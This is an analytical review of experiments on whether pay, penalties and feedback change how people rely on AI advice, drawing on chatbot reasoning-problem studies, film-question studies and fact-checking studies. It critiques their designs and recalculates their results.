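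Neither of Haduong and Smith's designs isolates the effect of a loss. The first compared possible losses with fixed pay, so the groups differed both in whether they were paid for accuracy and in how that pay was presented. The later experiment added a penalty to an existing bonus, which raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30. To isolate the effect, an experiment would keep the final payments the same and vary only whether participants start with the full bonus and lose money for mistakes or start with nothing and earn money for correct answers.

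### Choosing between a person and an algorithm

Bizer and colleagues compared possible losses with possible gains in an experiment with 200 students, who first earned money in a tedious coding task. Half received 5 euros in cash and could then lose 3 of them in an investment decision. The other half received 2 euros and could gain 3 more. Everyone chose between an algorithm with a 70 percent chance of the better outcome and a human expert with a 60 percent chance. Students in both groups would end up with either 2 or 5 euros, and choosing the algorithm would yield 30 cents more on average than choosing the expert.

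Of the students who could gain money, 91 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 77 percent of those who could lose money (p = 0.007). The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people avoid algorithms more when the consequences seem more serious, and that losing 3 euros seems more serious than not gaining 3 euros. Loss aversion alone can't explain the result, because the algorithm was also the better way to avoid a loss, so students who minded losses more had more reason to choose it.

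Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, found that the prospect of losing money could reduce algorithm aversion. When good performance earned money, participants strongly preferred to delegate a decision to a human assistant, even if the AI had outperformed the human. When poor performance cost them money they already had, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. This held for tasks of varying complexity and incentives of different sizes. The researchers attribute the change to greater "situational awareness", roughly how closely people attend to the task.

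Similar rates of delegation to the AI and to the human don't show that people are choosing well, since people who pay close attention should prefer the AI if it does better than the human. The rates can also become similar either because more people delegate to the AI or because fewer delegate to the human, and these would have quite different implications for engagement with AI.

Bizer and colleagues' students knew the exact odds, and nearly all of them chose the algorithm when they could gain money, so there was little aversion to reduce. Bockstedt and Buckman's participants, by contrast, began with a strong preference for the human. In both studies, the prospect of a loss moved choices closer to an even split. Perhaps it makes people reconsider whatever they would otherwise have chosen, for better or worse, but two studies with such different tasks are weak evidence for this.

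### Leaving the work to the helper

People who face losses may also work harder alone and then hand over more of the work once they have help. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) had 397 people search for the best of 576 possible combinations of settings on two dials. Participants searched twice alone and then twice with an AI that controlled one of the dials. Better settings earned a larger bonus. Some people saw their results as points gained and others as points lost.

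People in the loss group tried more settings than the gain group when they worked alone. With the AI, they tried about 20 fewer settings over two searches than they had alone, while the gain group tried only about six fewer. The loss group's scores also fell, while the gain group's stayed about the same. Most of the drop in effort was in fine-tuning, as if people expected the AI to do it. The AI was a simple program that sometimes accepted worse settings to explore, and nobody had told the participants how it worked. Fatigue may explain some of the decline, because everyone searched alone first. It would have to have affected the loss group more, which is possible because they had worked harder at the start.

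## Pay and immediate feedback for reasoning problems solved with a chatbot

Some reasoning problems have a tempting wrong answer that anyone who doubts it can check with simple arithmetic, whereas studying a hotel review for longer rarely reveals whether it is fake. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people such reasoning problems and a chatbot secretly set to be wrong about half the time. In one of their three experiments, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's mistakes about twice as often as other participants. They also solved many more problems without any help, which makes the result harder to interpret.

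### A chatbot with hidden instructions

Shaw and Nave used seven reworded problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to separate quick, intuitive answers from considered ones. Participants typed in their answers. In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

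The survey page included a ChatGPT window, which participants could ignore or use however they liked. If they asked about the current problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. People without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the problems. People with access to it opened the chat on just over half of their problems. They solved 71 percent when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong, including problems on which they didn't ask it anything. When they asked and got a wrong answer, they followed it 80 percent of the time. The second experiment added a 30-second limit, which lowered accuracy, but people still did much better when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong.

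### What counts as surrender

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand a task to a tool such as a calculator but stay in charge of the reasoning.

The definition concerns how people think, but Shaw and Nave measure surrender from the answers people gave. They count every case where someone asks the chatbot, gets a wrong answer and submits it. That includes someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to come up with themselves, so the count can include someone who had already thought of 10 cents and only wanted confirmation. A person who rejects a wrong answer and gives the right one counts as offloading, even if they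 solved the problem without using anything the chatbot wrote.

The 80 percent figure therefore overstates how many mistakes the chatbot caused. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 31.5 percent better measures the harm. Nave makes a similar point in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), saying that good advice would raise accuracy in any case and that the key finding is that wrong advice leaves people worse off than having no AI.

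Other researchers have quickly taken up the term. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) interprets a decline in what students retain from maths problems as large-scale surrender. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, closed survey questions failed to detect surrender, which appeared only in students' own descriptions of their experience. Counting how often people follow a chatbot may detect it just as poorly.

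### Twenty cents and an immediate verdict

The third experiment had 450 online participants. All of them could use the chatbot on six problems and had to solve one, placed at random, without it. For each correct answer, people in the treated group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery. If there was a single prize, an entry was worth about 2 cents. They also learned after every answer whether it was right. The control group got no bonus and no feedback. (The paper's text puts 238 people in the treated group and 212 in the control group, but its trial counts and standard errors imply the reverse.)

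| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice, when they asked | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice, when they asked | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Discrimination | about 8 points | about 35 points |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct, chatbot set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct, chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The treated group overrode 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. The treated group's discrimination was more than four times the control group's. The control group's discrimination was not unusually low, since people without a bonus, feedback or a time limit had 13 points in the first experiment and 6 in the second.

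Acceptance of wrong advice fell by 22 points, about as much as the estimated fall in the maze study when the bonus rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. The maze results didn't show whether people had become suspicious of the AI in general. In this study, people also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had not become suspicious in general.

### Why the accuracy gap persisted

The results for accuracy are less impressive. The treated group was 12.5 points more accurate than the control group when the chatbot was set to be right and 14.8 points more accurate when it was set to be wrong, and these gains did not differ reliably. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of problem was 38 points in the control group and about 36 in the treated group. Among frequent users, who opened the chat on at least two problems, it narrowed only from about 50 to 44 points.

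A large gap can persist despite better discrimination because the two measures combine the same behaviour differently. Consider only the problems on which someone opens the chat. If the chatbot is right, they answer correctly only by following it. If it is wrong, they answer correctly only by overriding it and finding the right answer, which people who overrode it usually did. Ignoring the few failed attempts gives:

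accuracy gap = rate of following right advice − rate of overriding wrong advice

discrimination = rate of following right advice − rate of following wrong advice

Someone who accepts every answer has a gap of 100 points and no discrimination, while someone who accepts all the right answers and rejects all the wrong ones has no gap and 100 points of discrimination. The gap was about 68 points in the control group (87.6 − 20.0) and 50 points in the treated group (92.2 − 42.3), so treatment reduced the gap by 18 points while raising discrimination by 27. The gap remained large because treated people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They also accepted more of the right answers, which improved their discrimination but widened the gap a little.

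The gaps that Shaw and Nave report are smaller and changed less because they include problems on which people never opened the chat, so the hidden instructions could have no effect. Chance, or slightly more frequent use of the chat in the treated group, could account for the rest.

### Better at using the chatbot or better at the problems?

The treated group solved 64.2 percent of the problems they faced without the chatbot, compared with 42.4 percent for the control group. This difference matters because discrimination also rises when people get better at the task.

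If everyone had ignored the chatbot and every mistake had been the tempting wrong answer, the control group's answers would have matched right advice 42.4 percent of the time and wrong advice 57.6 percent, for a discrimination of minus 15 points. The treated group's answers would have matched 64.2 and 35.8 percent of the time, for a discrimination of plus 28. Better problem-solving alone would then have raised discrimination by about 44 points, more than the 27 that Shaw and Nave observed.

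Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios avoid this difficulty by using each person's first answer, but Shaw and Nave's participants gave only one answer per problem. The group averages allow a rough substitute. Without the chatbot, the control group got 57.6 percent of problems wrong. When the chatbot was set to be right, they got 31.5 percent wrong, so it removed 45 percent of their mistakes. The same calculation can be done for the treated group, and for the correct answers people lost when the chatbot was set to be wrong:

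| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes removed by a right chatbot | 45% | 47% |
| Correct answers lost to a wrong chatbot | 28% | 29% |

Relative to their accuracy alone, the two groups gained about as much when the chatbot was right and lost about as much when it was wrong. A wrong chatbot lowered the treated group's accuracy by more points (19 against 12), but only because that group was more accurate to begin with. These percentages are imprecise because each person solved just one problem without the chatbot. The difference between the groups has a standard error of roughly eight points in each row, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement in how people used the chatbot. Still, the simplest reading is that treated people got better at the problems and fell for tempting answers less often, whether they thought of those answers themselves or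 got them from the chatbot.

Results from the first experiment fit this reading. People who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, were less likely to follow wrong advice. But people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, so problem-solving skill was not the only influence.

Judging by their confidence, participants also seemed largely unaware of when the chatbot had misled them. Across both groups in the third experiment, they got 38 percent of the problems right when the chatbot was set to be wrong and 74 percent when it was set to be right, but they were about equally sure of their final answers. Their average confidence was 82 percent with the chatbot and 77.5 percent without it.

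The chatbot did not improve the treated group's overall accuracy. They got 63.3 percent of problems right with it and 64.2 percent without it, while the control group got 49.6 percent right with it and 42.4 percent without it. The chatbot was right half the time. If both groups used it in much the same way, this difference would be expected, because people who make fewer mistakes on their own have less to gain from its correct answers and more to lose from its wrong ones. A more reliable chatbot would probably have helped the treated group too.

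### Who chose to ask

The rates of following and overriding advice cover only problems on which participants chose to open the chat. This complicates comparing the groups, because people may open it for different reasons when they have money at stake. If the bonus led good solvers to use the chatbot to check answers they had already worked out, they would reject its mistakes, and the treated group's override rate would rise even if nobody had changed how they treated advice. If careful people instead stopped asking after feedback exposed a wrong answer, the remaining users would be the more trusting ones, and the override rate would understate any improvement.

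Shaw and Nave don't report how often each group opened the chat in this experiment, but their standard errors allow an estimate, because the standard error of a percentage depends on the number of answers behind it. The treated group consulted the chat about 760 times and the control group about 820 times, which is around 60 percent of the available problems in both groups, give or take several percentage points. The bonus and feedback evidently did not discourage many people from asking, though the groups may still have differed in who asked and about which kinds of problems.

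These estimates also give a rate for all the problems on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, whether or not people asked it. In the control group, people asked and then gave its wrong answer on roughly 45 percent of these problems, compared with roughly 35 percent in the treated group. This reduction of about 10 percentage points is less than half as large as the fall from 80 to 58 percent among those who asked.

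### Money or feedback?

The treated group received both money and feedback, so the experiment can't show what either would have done alone. The paper consistently describes them as a combined treatment. In the interview with The Capitol Forum, however, Shaw said that participants earned more for correct answers and didn't mention feedback. Someone who has read only a summary like that could easily take the result as evidence about pay alone.

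Feedback probably caused much of the difference between the groups. A person who confidently answers "10 cents" and is told this is wrong learns that the problems are harder than they look. If the answer came from the chatbot, they also learn that it makes mistakes. The control group got neither warning and could reasonably expect ChatGPT to manage simple arithmetic. A rise of 22 points in unaided accuracy is also large for 20 cents a problem, given that Camerer and Hogarth most often found no effect of pay on average performance. When Hogarth and colleagues showed participants the correct answers in a different task, pay made no significant difference.

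On the other hand, feedback had little time to teach people about the chatbot. It could not help with the first problem, and treated participants received wrong advice slightly less than twice each on average, so many had at most one chance to apply what they had learned. Money could have worked from the start, and these are problems on which a little more thought often helps. It may also have made people pay more attention to the feedback. (A less welcome possibility is that it tempted some to break the rule against outside help, which would have raised their accuracy on the problem without the chatbot.)

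Separating the effects of pay and feedback would take four groups: one with pay, one with feedback, one with both and one with neither. Comparing answers to the first problem in the existing experiment, which people gave before receiving any feedback, would partly separate them. Only about 55 to 60 people in each group would have asked for help on that problem and received a wrong answer, but that is probably enough to detect a difference as large as the one across all the problems.

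No one seems to have published a direct replication since Shaw and Nave released their paper in January 2026. *Thinking Twice* (2026) used similar brain teasers and let some participants answer alone before seeing ChatGPT's response, but the chatbot's answers were accurate, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught its mistakes. The nearest later evidence on pay is from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which found that rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people seek and follow an AI's wrong advice less often.

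## Film questions on which the AI was usually wrong

Outside an experiment, people can often say that they don't know, which may be their best answer when a mistake would do more harm than silence. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people said they didn't know, but Marcoccia and colleagues did, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Three of these experiments also varied whether participants were paid for accuracy, without adding feedback, so their results come closer to showing the effect of payment alone.

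### A turtle, a hairstyle and a car

All participants answered the same six questions about films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle that a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy. The researchers looked for visual details too minor for anyone to have written much about them online, because language models learn mostly from text and tend to make up details missing from that text. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time. Three better-known chatbots were often right, though all three got the question about Monica's car wrong.

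In Study 1a, 314 people received 30 pence however well they did, and about half of them could ask the AI each question. People without the AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people with it declined 6 percent. The AI failed to reply to about one request in ten, so for Study 1b, with 310 people, the researchers used recorded answers, keeping three for each question and showing one at random. In Study 1b, people declined 44 percent of the questions without the AI and 3 percent with it. The later studies used the same recordings.

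Two of the researchers marked the answers by hand. They counted a blank, an "I don't know" or random typing as declining to answer, but a hesitant "green?" as an answer. They were generous about what was correct, accepting "a car" for Monica's blue 2008 Toyota Aygo and green, brown or blue for the turtle. Someone with no idea might therefore have been marked right for writing "a car", while someone who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" was presumably marked wrong. Part of the harm from the AI may have come from people giving its precise wrong answers instead of vague ones of their own.

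The paper describes the AI's recorded answers as incorrect, but two of the 18 (a green turtle and a white football kit) match answers the researchers accepted. Someone who copied the AI every time would therefore score about 11 percent.

### When it pays to decline

A wrong guess cost nothing in the first two studies, so nobody had a financial reason to hold back. Studies 2 to 4 divided people at random into four groups, with or without the AI and with or without money at stake. People with stakes earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. If p is the chance of being right, an answer is worth this many cents on average:

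10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20 × p − 10

The average payoff from answering is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is above one half. Someone who is 40 percent likely to be right loses 2 cents on average by answering, so they should decline.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a general version of this rule for grading AI systems. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. This threshold is 50 percent when the penalty equals the reward and 90 percent when the penalty is nine times the reward.

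People do adjust to such rules when they have only their memory to consult. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) paid students one shekel for each right answer to general-knowledge questions. A wrong answer cost one group a shekel and another group ten, so to earn the most, students should have answered only when at least 50 percent sure in the first group and 91 percent sure in the second. The researchers estimated from the students' confidence ratings that their actual thresholds were 61 and 84 percent. The heavier penalty made students more cautious, but the difference between the groups was smaller than the payments justified.

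### Declining and being right

The three studies with stakes differed slightly. In Study 2 (812 people), the researchers explained the payments once at the start and asked people to rate their confidence after each question. They later suspected that the ratings had encouraged guessing and that people had forgotten the money. In Study 3 (843 people), they dropped the ratings and reminded people of the payments at every question. Study 4 (853 people) was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared without people asking for it.

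| | Declined, flat pay | Declined, stakes | Right, flat pay | Right, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Study 2, AI | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3, no AI | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Study 3, AI | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4, no AI | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Study 4, AI | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

On flat pay, people with the AI scored about what they would have scored by copying its answers. Stakes raised their share of right answers by five to eight percentage points in every study, but they still did much worse than people without the AI. Stakes closed a little over a third of that gap in Studies 3 and 4, and less than a tenth in Study 2.

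Among people without the AI, stakes raised the share of right answers only in Study 2. Money can't make people remember a film they never saw, so some people may have looked up the answers. The researchers did not record whether anyone did. But if people had regularly looked up answers for 10 cents, the groups without the AI should have improved in Studies 3 and 4 too.

Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the predictions that stakes would make people decline more often and that having the AI would weaken this effect. They did not find this interaction in any of the three studies. In Study 3, for example, stakes raised the rate of declining by nine points without the AI and six points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The standard errors on these differences were three or four points, so the studies could have missed a moderate weakening.

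The result also depends on measuring changes in percentage points rather than in relative terms. In Study 3, stakes raised the rate of declining from 1.7 to 7.8 percent among people with the AI, more than a fourfold increase, and by little more than a quarter among people without it. In relative terms, money had a larger effect on people with the AI, the reverse of the prediction. But very few of them declined under either kind of pay, and a low rate can multiply several times without much change in what people do.

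The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combined figures from two studies. It reported that the rate at which people declined to answer fell from 44 to 3 percent with the AI, and rose to only 8 percent when they were paid for accuracy. The first two figures come from Study 1b and the last from Study 3, where people on flat pay without the AI declined much less often than 44 percent of the time.

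### Asking less and believing less

Having money at stake also made people consult the AI less often. In Study 2, people on flat pay consulted it on an average of 5.44 of the six questions, compared with 4.93 for people with money at stake. In Study 3, the averages were 5.27 and 4.53. Both differences are statistically significant, but people with money at stake still consulted the AI on at least three quarters of the questions on average.

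Asking the AI less often could explain most of the improvement in these two studies. Stakes reduced wrong answers per person by 0.46 in Study 2 and 0.70 in Study 3, and reduced requests by 0.50 and 0.74. If people mainly stopped asking about films they remembered, skipping a request could have prevented a mistake nearly every time. But the two drops may be similar by coincidence. Perhaps skipping some requests made no difference, and people also rejected more of the answers they requested.

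In Study 4 everyone saw the AI's answer without having to ask, and financial stakes lowered the number of wrong answers by 0.78 per person, slightly more than in Study 3. A little over half of this drop came from extra right answers, and the rest came from people declining to answer more often. The drop suggests that money made people less willing to follow advice that was already on the screen, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not report how often people's answers matched the AI's. Study 4's comparison of people with and without stakes is also cleaner than Shaw and Nave's rates of following advice, which covered only the problems on which people had chosen to ask.

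The near disappearance of "I don't know" is harder to interpret in Studies 1 to 3, because asking the AI can itself be an admission of not knowing. Someone who consults it on five questions out of six isn't claiming to know much about films. An earlier experiment shows that people's willingness to say they don't know depends on what saying so leads to. *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know*, from the University of Waterloo, describes how Evan Risko and colleagues asked about 100 people whether they knew the answers to general-knowledge questions. People with internet access had to look up whatever they said they didn't know, and they were about 5 percent more likely to say so than people without access. Saying "I don't know" led to an answer in that experiment, whereas in the film studies people could get the AI's answer first, and saying "I don't know" afterwards meant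 rejecting it.

That explanation does not cover Study 4, where people had no request to make and those on flat pay still declined only 1 percent of the questions.

### What people earned

The earnings depend on what the share of right answers is a share of. Marcoccia and colleagues counted right answers out of all six questions, including those a person declined. The share of wrong answers is therefore whatever remains after subtracting both the right and the declined ones. For people with stakes in Study 2, using the unrounded figures, that gives:

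without AI: 100 − 33.4 − 21.1 = 45.5 percent wrong

with AI: 100 − 17.3 − 1.8 = 80.9 percent wrong

Average earnings over six questions at 10 cents each are then:

without AI: 60 × (0.334 − 0.455) = −7.3 cents

with AI: 60 × (0.173 − 0.809) = −38.2 cents

Anyone who declined all six questions would have finished on zero, ahead of the average person in either group. (Reading the 33.4 percent as a share of the answers people gave would more than double the first loss, to about 16 cents.)

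By the same scoring, people on flat pay would have lost 16.5 cents without the AI and 47.2 cents with it. Having money at stake therefore improved the result by about nine cents, with or without the AI. Having the AI worsened the result by about 31 cents, whether or not people had money at stake.

Participants may have doubted that the researchers would collect these losses, since a loss of 38 cents is about as much as the 30-pence base fee. Koriat and Goldsmith told their students that they would not have to pay any losses. Guessing is more attractive if the total can't fall below zero. Someone who answers all six questions and is right a third of the time would, on average, lose 20 cents under the full rule but gain about 2 cents if the researchers cancelled any debt. People who expected their debts to be cancelled had less reason to decline questions, with or without the AI. The effect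 of stakes on declining might be larger where people have to pay their losses.

### Confident enough to answer

In Study 2, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With money at stake, confidence averaged 37.7 without the AI and 73.5 with it. The gap was larger on flat pay, where the averages were 29.6 and 75.9. Having money at stake raised confidence by eight points among people without the AI and made no clear difference among people with it.

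Those ratings largely explain why people with the AI hardly ever declined to answer. Someone who believes they have a 73.5 percent chance of being right expects to earn 4.7 cents per answer, or about 28 cents over six questions, so answering is the better choice under the payment rule. Their mistake was overestimating their accuracy, since they were right on only 17 percent of the questions.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who have seen a fluent answer lower the confidence threshold at which they respond. Their confidence figures could also fit a constant threshold of 50 percent, with people no longer declining because the AI had pushed their confidence above it. Koriat and Goldsmith distinguish confidence from the threshold, and one of their experiments shows how badly an ordinary threshold can work when confidence is misplaced. They mixed standard questions with deceptive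 ones that bring a wrong answer to mind, such as the capital of Australia, which many people believe is Sydney. The students applied about the same threshold to both kinds. The answers they chose to give were right 75 percent of the time on the standard questions and 21 percent on the deceptive ones.

A confident wrong answer from an AI may turn an obscure film question into a deceptive one, because people no longer realize that they don't know the answer. For example, someone who knew they had no idea what car Monica drives now has a specific make, model and year from the AI.

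Study 2 recorded both confidence and declining, so in principle one could estimate each person's threshold as Koriat and Goldsmith did, by finding the confidence level that best separates the answers people gave from those they withheld. The estimates would be very rough, because each person had only six questions and people with the AI declined almost none. The averages show that people without the AI sometimes broke the rule, risking 10 cents on an answer they were less than 50 percent sure of. With money at stake, they answered 79 percent of the questions. If they had been at least 50 percent sure of every answer they gave, their average confidence across all questions would have been at least 39.5, but it was 37.7.

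The confidence ratings also bear on how much blame the participants deserve. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in declining can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants could act only on what they expected of it. The researchers never told them which model it was, and someone used to a chatbot that gets most film questions right could reasonably trust this one. Guo and colleagues' criticism of outcome-based measures implies that following advice can be reasonable even when it turns out badly. It would be harder to defend people who kept trusting the AI after seeing it get the kit wrong in a film they knew well.

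### Distrust or discrimination

Using an AI that was nearly always wrong made any effect on overreliance easy to see, but it gave people almost no correct advice to follow. People who had become suspicious of all its advice and people who had learned to recognise its mistakes would both reject more of its answers and score better.

The caution that helped people on these film questions would lower their scores if the AI were reliable. Suppose stakes make people reject an extra 13 of every 100 AI answers, roughly the fall in wrong answers in Study 4, and that they choose those 13 at random. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, they would reject about 12 right answers. If they then answered those 13 questions themselves and were right 27 percent of the time, as in that study, they would get between three and four right. They would end up with about eight fewer right answers per 100.

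The extra correct answers are weak evidence that people did something better than distrust every AI answer, because getting one usually required both rejecting the AI's answer and knowing or guessing the correct one. But anyone who ignored the AI and gave their own first answer would have done both on about a quarter of the questions, without any skill at spotting errors.

The recordings from Study 4 allow a limited test. About a third of the people with the AI saw the acceptable answer that the turtle is green, and the others saw that it is grey or yellow. The researchers could check whether stakes made people reject "grey" and "yellow" more often while still accepting "green" as often. Each payment group would have only about 70 people who saw "green", so the check would detect only a large difference. Many people would also guess that a turtle is green without the AI's help.

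## Fact-checkers offered a bonus for accuracy

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had participants check facts and offered some of them an accuracy bonus worth an hour's pay. Unlike the AI in the film studies, theirs was right somewhat more often than wrong, so they could see both how its help improved people's answers and how its mistakes misled them. The bonus did not clearly make participants more accurate, and people who saw the AI's verdict still tended to go along with its mistakes.

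### Sentences the AI was unsure about

Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. A typical sentence was that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Participants could search the web. The researchers compared their answers with the majority view of three trained fact-checkers.

The AI assistant broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. Across all 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for people. It makes sense to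 leave such sentences to people, and the bonus results cover only these 280.

Some participants worked alone, some saw the search results and selected quotations, and some also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Jain and colleagues paid everyone by the hour. In the bonus groups, anyone who rated at least six sentences and got at least 80 percent of them right earned another hour's pay.

| Help | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
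|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 67.1% |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. But the bonus led people to spend longer on each sentence, by about the same amount whatever help they had.

The experiment could still have missed a modest effect. The reported standard errors, converted into percentage points, give 95 percent intervals for the bonus's effect on accuracy from about three points worse to eight points better for people working alone, and from seven or eight points worse to four points better for the other groups. The quotations raised accuracy by six points among people without a bonus, so the bonus might have helped people working alone just as much.

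The quotations added 3.5 points among people who could earn the bonus, compared with 6 points among those who could not. Jain and colleagues also conclude from this that the bonus reduced the benefit of assistance, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

Another weakness is that the two bonus groups with assistance took part a week after the groups in the table's other column, and the researchers note that performance can vary from week to week. Practice can't explain why the bonus groups did no better, since any extra practice by then would have helped them. But participants that week may have been less careful, which could have hidden a benefit of the bonus.

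One result did favour the bonus. On sentences the AI got wrong, people working alone were right 67.1 percent of the time with the bonus and 61.4 percent without it (p = 0.049). They never saw the AI's verdict, so the bonus can't have helped them resist it. Jain and colleagues suggest that the money helped with harder sentences, since people working alone also found the ones the AI got wrong more difficult. They may be right, but the overall averages imply that accuracy on the other sentences slipped from about 71 to 70 percent. The evidence for a benefit is weak because the p-value is so close to 0.05 and the study made many comparisons.

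### The verdict still misled people

The researchers scored every answer as either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so discrimination follows from the accuracy figures alone:

discrimination = accuracy when the AI is right + accuracy when the AI is wrong − 100

Even people working alone get a score on this measure. The figures without a bonus are:

| Help | AI right | AI wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
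| None | 71% | 61% | 33 points |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 43 points |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | about 31 points |

The 45 percent figure is estimated from the group's overall accuracy. The verdict made people agree with the AI about 15 points more often when it was right and about 16 points more often when it was wrong, so its effect was almost entirely compliance. The quotations alone improved discrimination by about ten points.

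On sentences the AI got wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdict did much worse than people working alone, even with the bonus (p < 0.001). Based on the reported log-odds, their accuracy was roughly 40 percent, compared with 67 percent for people working alone with a bonus. Jain and colleagues had expected the bonus to reduce overreliance, as it had in the maze study, but found no sign that it did.

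### What the threshold pays

The bonus rule may be partly to blame. Consider someone who is right 70 percent of the time, close to the average here. Over ten ratings they need at least eight right answers. If each answer is an independent 70 percent chance, the probability of exactly eight is 23.3 percent, of nine 12.1 percent and of ten 2.8 percent, so they earn the bonus about 38 percent of the time. Over twenty ratings they need sixteen, and luck is less likely to carry them that far:

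| Chance of being right | Chance of the bonus, 10 ratings | Chance of the bonus, 20 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 60% | 17% | 5% |
| 70% | 38% | 24% |
| 75% | 53% | 41% |
| 80% | 68% | 63% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 95% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Over twenty ratings, improving from 70 to 75 percent accuracy raises a participant's chance of the bonus by nearly 18 percentage points, worth 18 percent of an hour's pay on average, so a typical participant had a fair amount to gain. The chance rises by only four points for someone who improves from 90 to 95 percent, and by about one point for someone who improves from 50 to 55 percent.

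Participants would have had to know how accurate they were, though. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time but believes the figure is 90 percent will think they have already secured the bonus.

The bonus rule also left out any sentence that a participant marked as needing no assessment, though the researchers scored those answers as wrong in their analysis. Participants who realised this could protect their bonus by marking hard sentences that way. A few such answers in every hundred would be enough to hide an accuracy gain of one or two points.

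Threshold bonuses can work in other tasks. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, paid online workers 50 cents to compare 20 pairs of images and say whether each pair was identical. Workers who could earn another dollar by getting 80 percent right did better than those who couldn't, including those who received the extra dollar unconditionally. In a proofreading task, offering a dollar for finding 75 percent of the errors that other workers found also helped. A target of 100 percent had no clear effect, perhaps because some workers gave up.

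*Power of Bonus in Pricing for Crowdsourcing* supports using thresholds rather than bonuses that rise steadily. In that 2018 experiment, a steadily rising bonus of up to $1.40 benefited the employer about as much as a 40-cent bonus with a 90 percent threshold, but cost 5.7 times as much, possibly because workers on the rising scale could stop halfway and keep part of the bonus. That option matters less when people are paid by the hour.

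### Was there anything left for effort to improve?

Ho and colleagues also found tasks in which a bonus made no clear difference. They asked 400 workers to transcribe short recordings of people with heavy accents, and tried bonus thresholds of 80, 85 and 90 percent. Workers without a bonus got 75.4 percent of the words right, so they had plenty of room to improve, but none of the thresholds produced a clear gain. Workers who spent longer on the recordings were no more accurate, whereas in proofreading and image comparison, more time went with better work. Ho and colleagues recommend running a small trial on fixed pay before offering a bonus, and plotting quality against time to see whether the two are related.

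For these participants, fact-checking may have been more like transcription. In the main experiments, people who saw only the assistant's search results took longer than any other group and were not significantly more accurate than people working alone. Reading more did not help them much unless the useful passages had been picked out for them.

Missing evidence doesn't fully explain the mistakes. On these same 280 sentences, individuals with search results and quotations were right 75.1 percent of the time in a later round, but the majority answer of several people was right 84.5 percent of the time. Many mistakes were therefore ones that other people avoided. The accuracy of people working alone also rose, from 67.3 to 74.1 percent, by a later round when participants had more practice. That is about four times the gain that came with the bonus, although the two rounds may have drawn somewhat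 different people. More skill or a second opinion seems to have improved accuracy more than extra care from the same person, and an hour's bonus would also pay for an hour of someone else's ratings.

Participants may already have been taking nearly as much care as they could. In the tutorial, they learned why catching false statements matters and were asked to put quality before quantity. They had to pass a quiz before starting, and those with an assistant read repeated warnings that it could mislead them. Because they were paid by the hour, finishing a sentence sooner earned them no extra money, which removed one of the usual reasons to accept an AI's answer without checking it.

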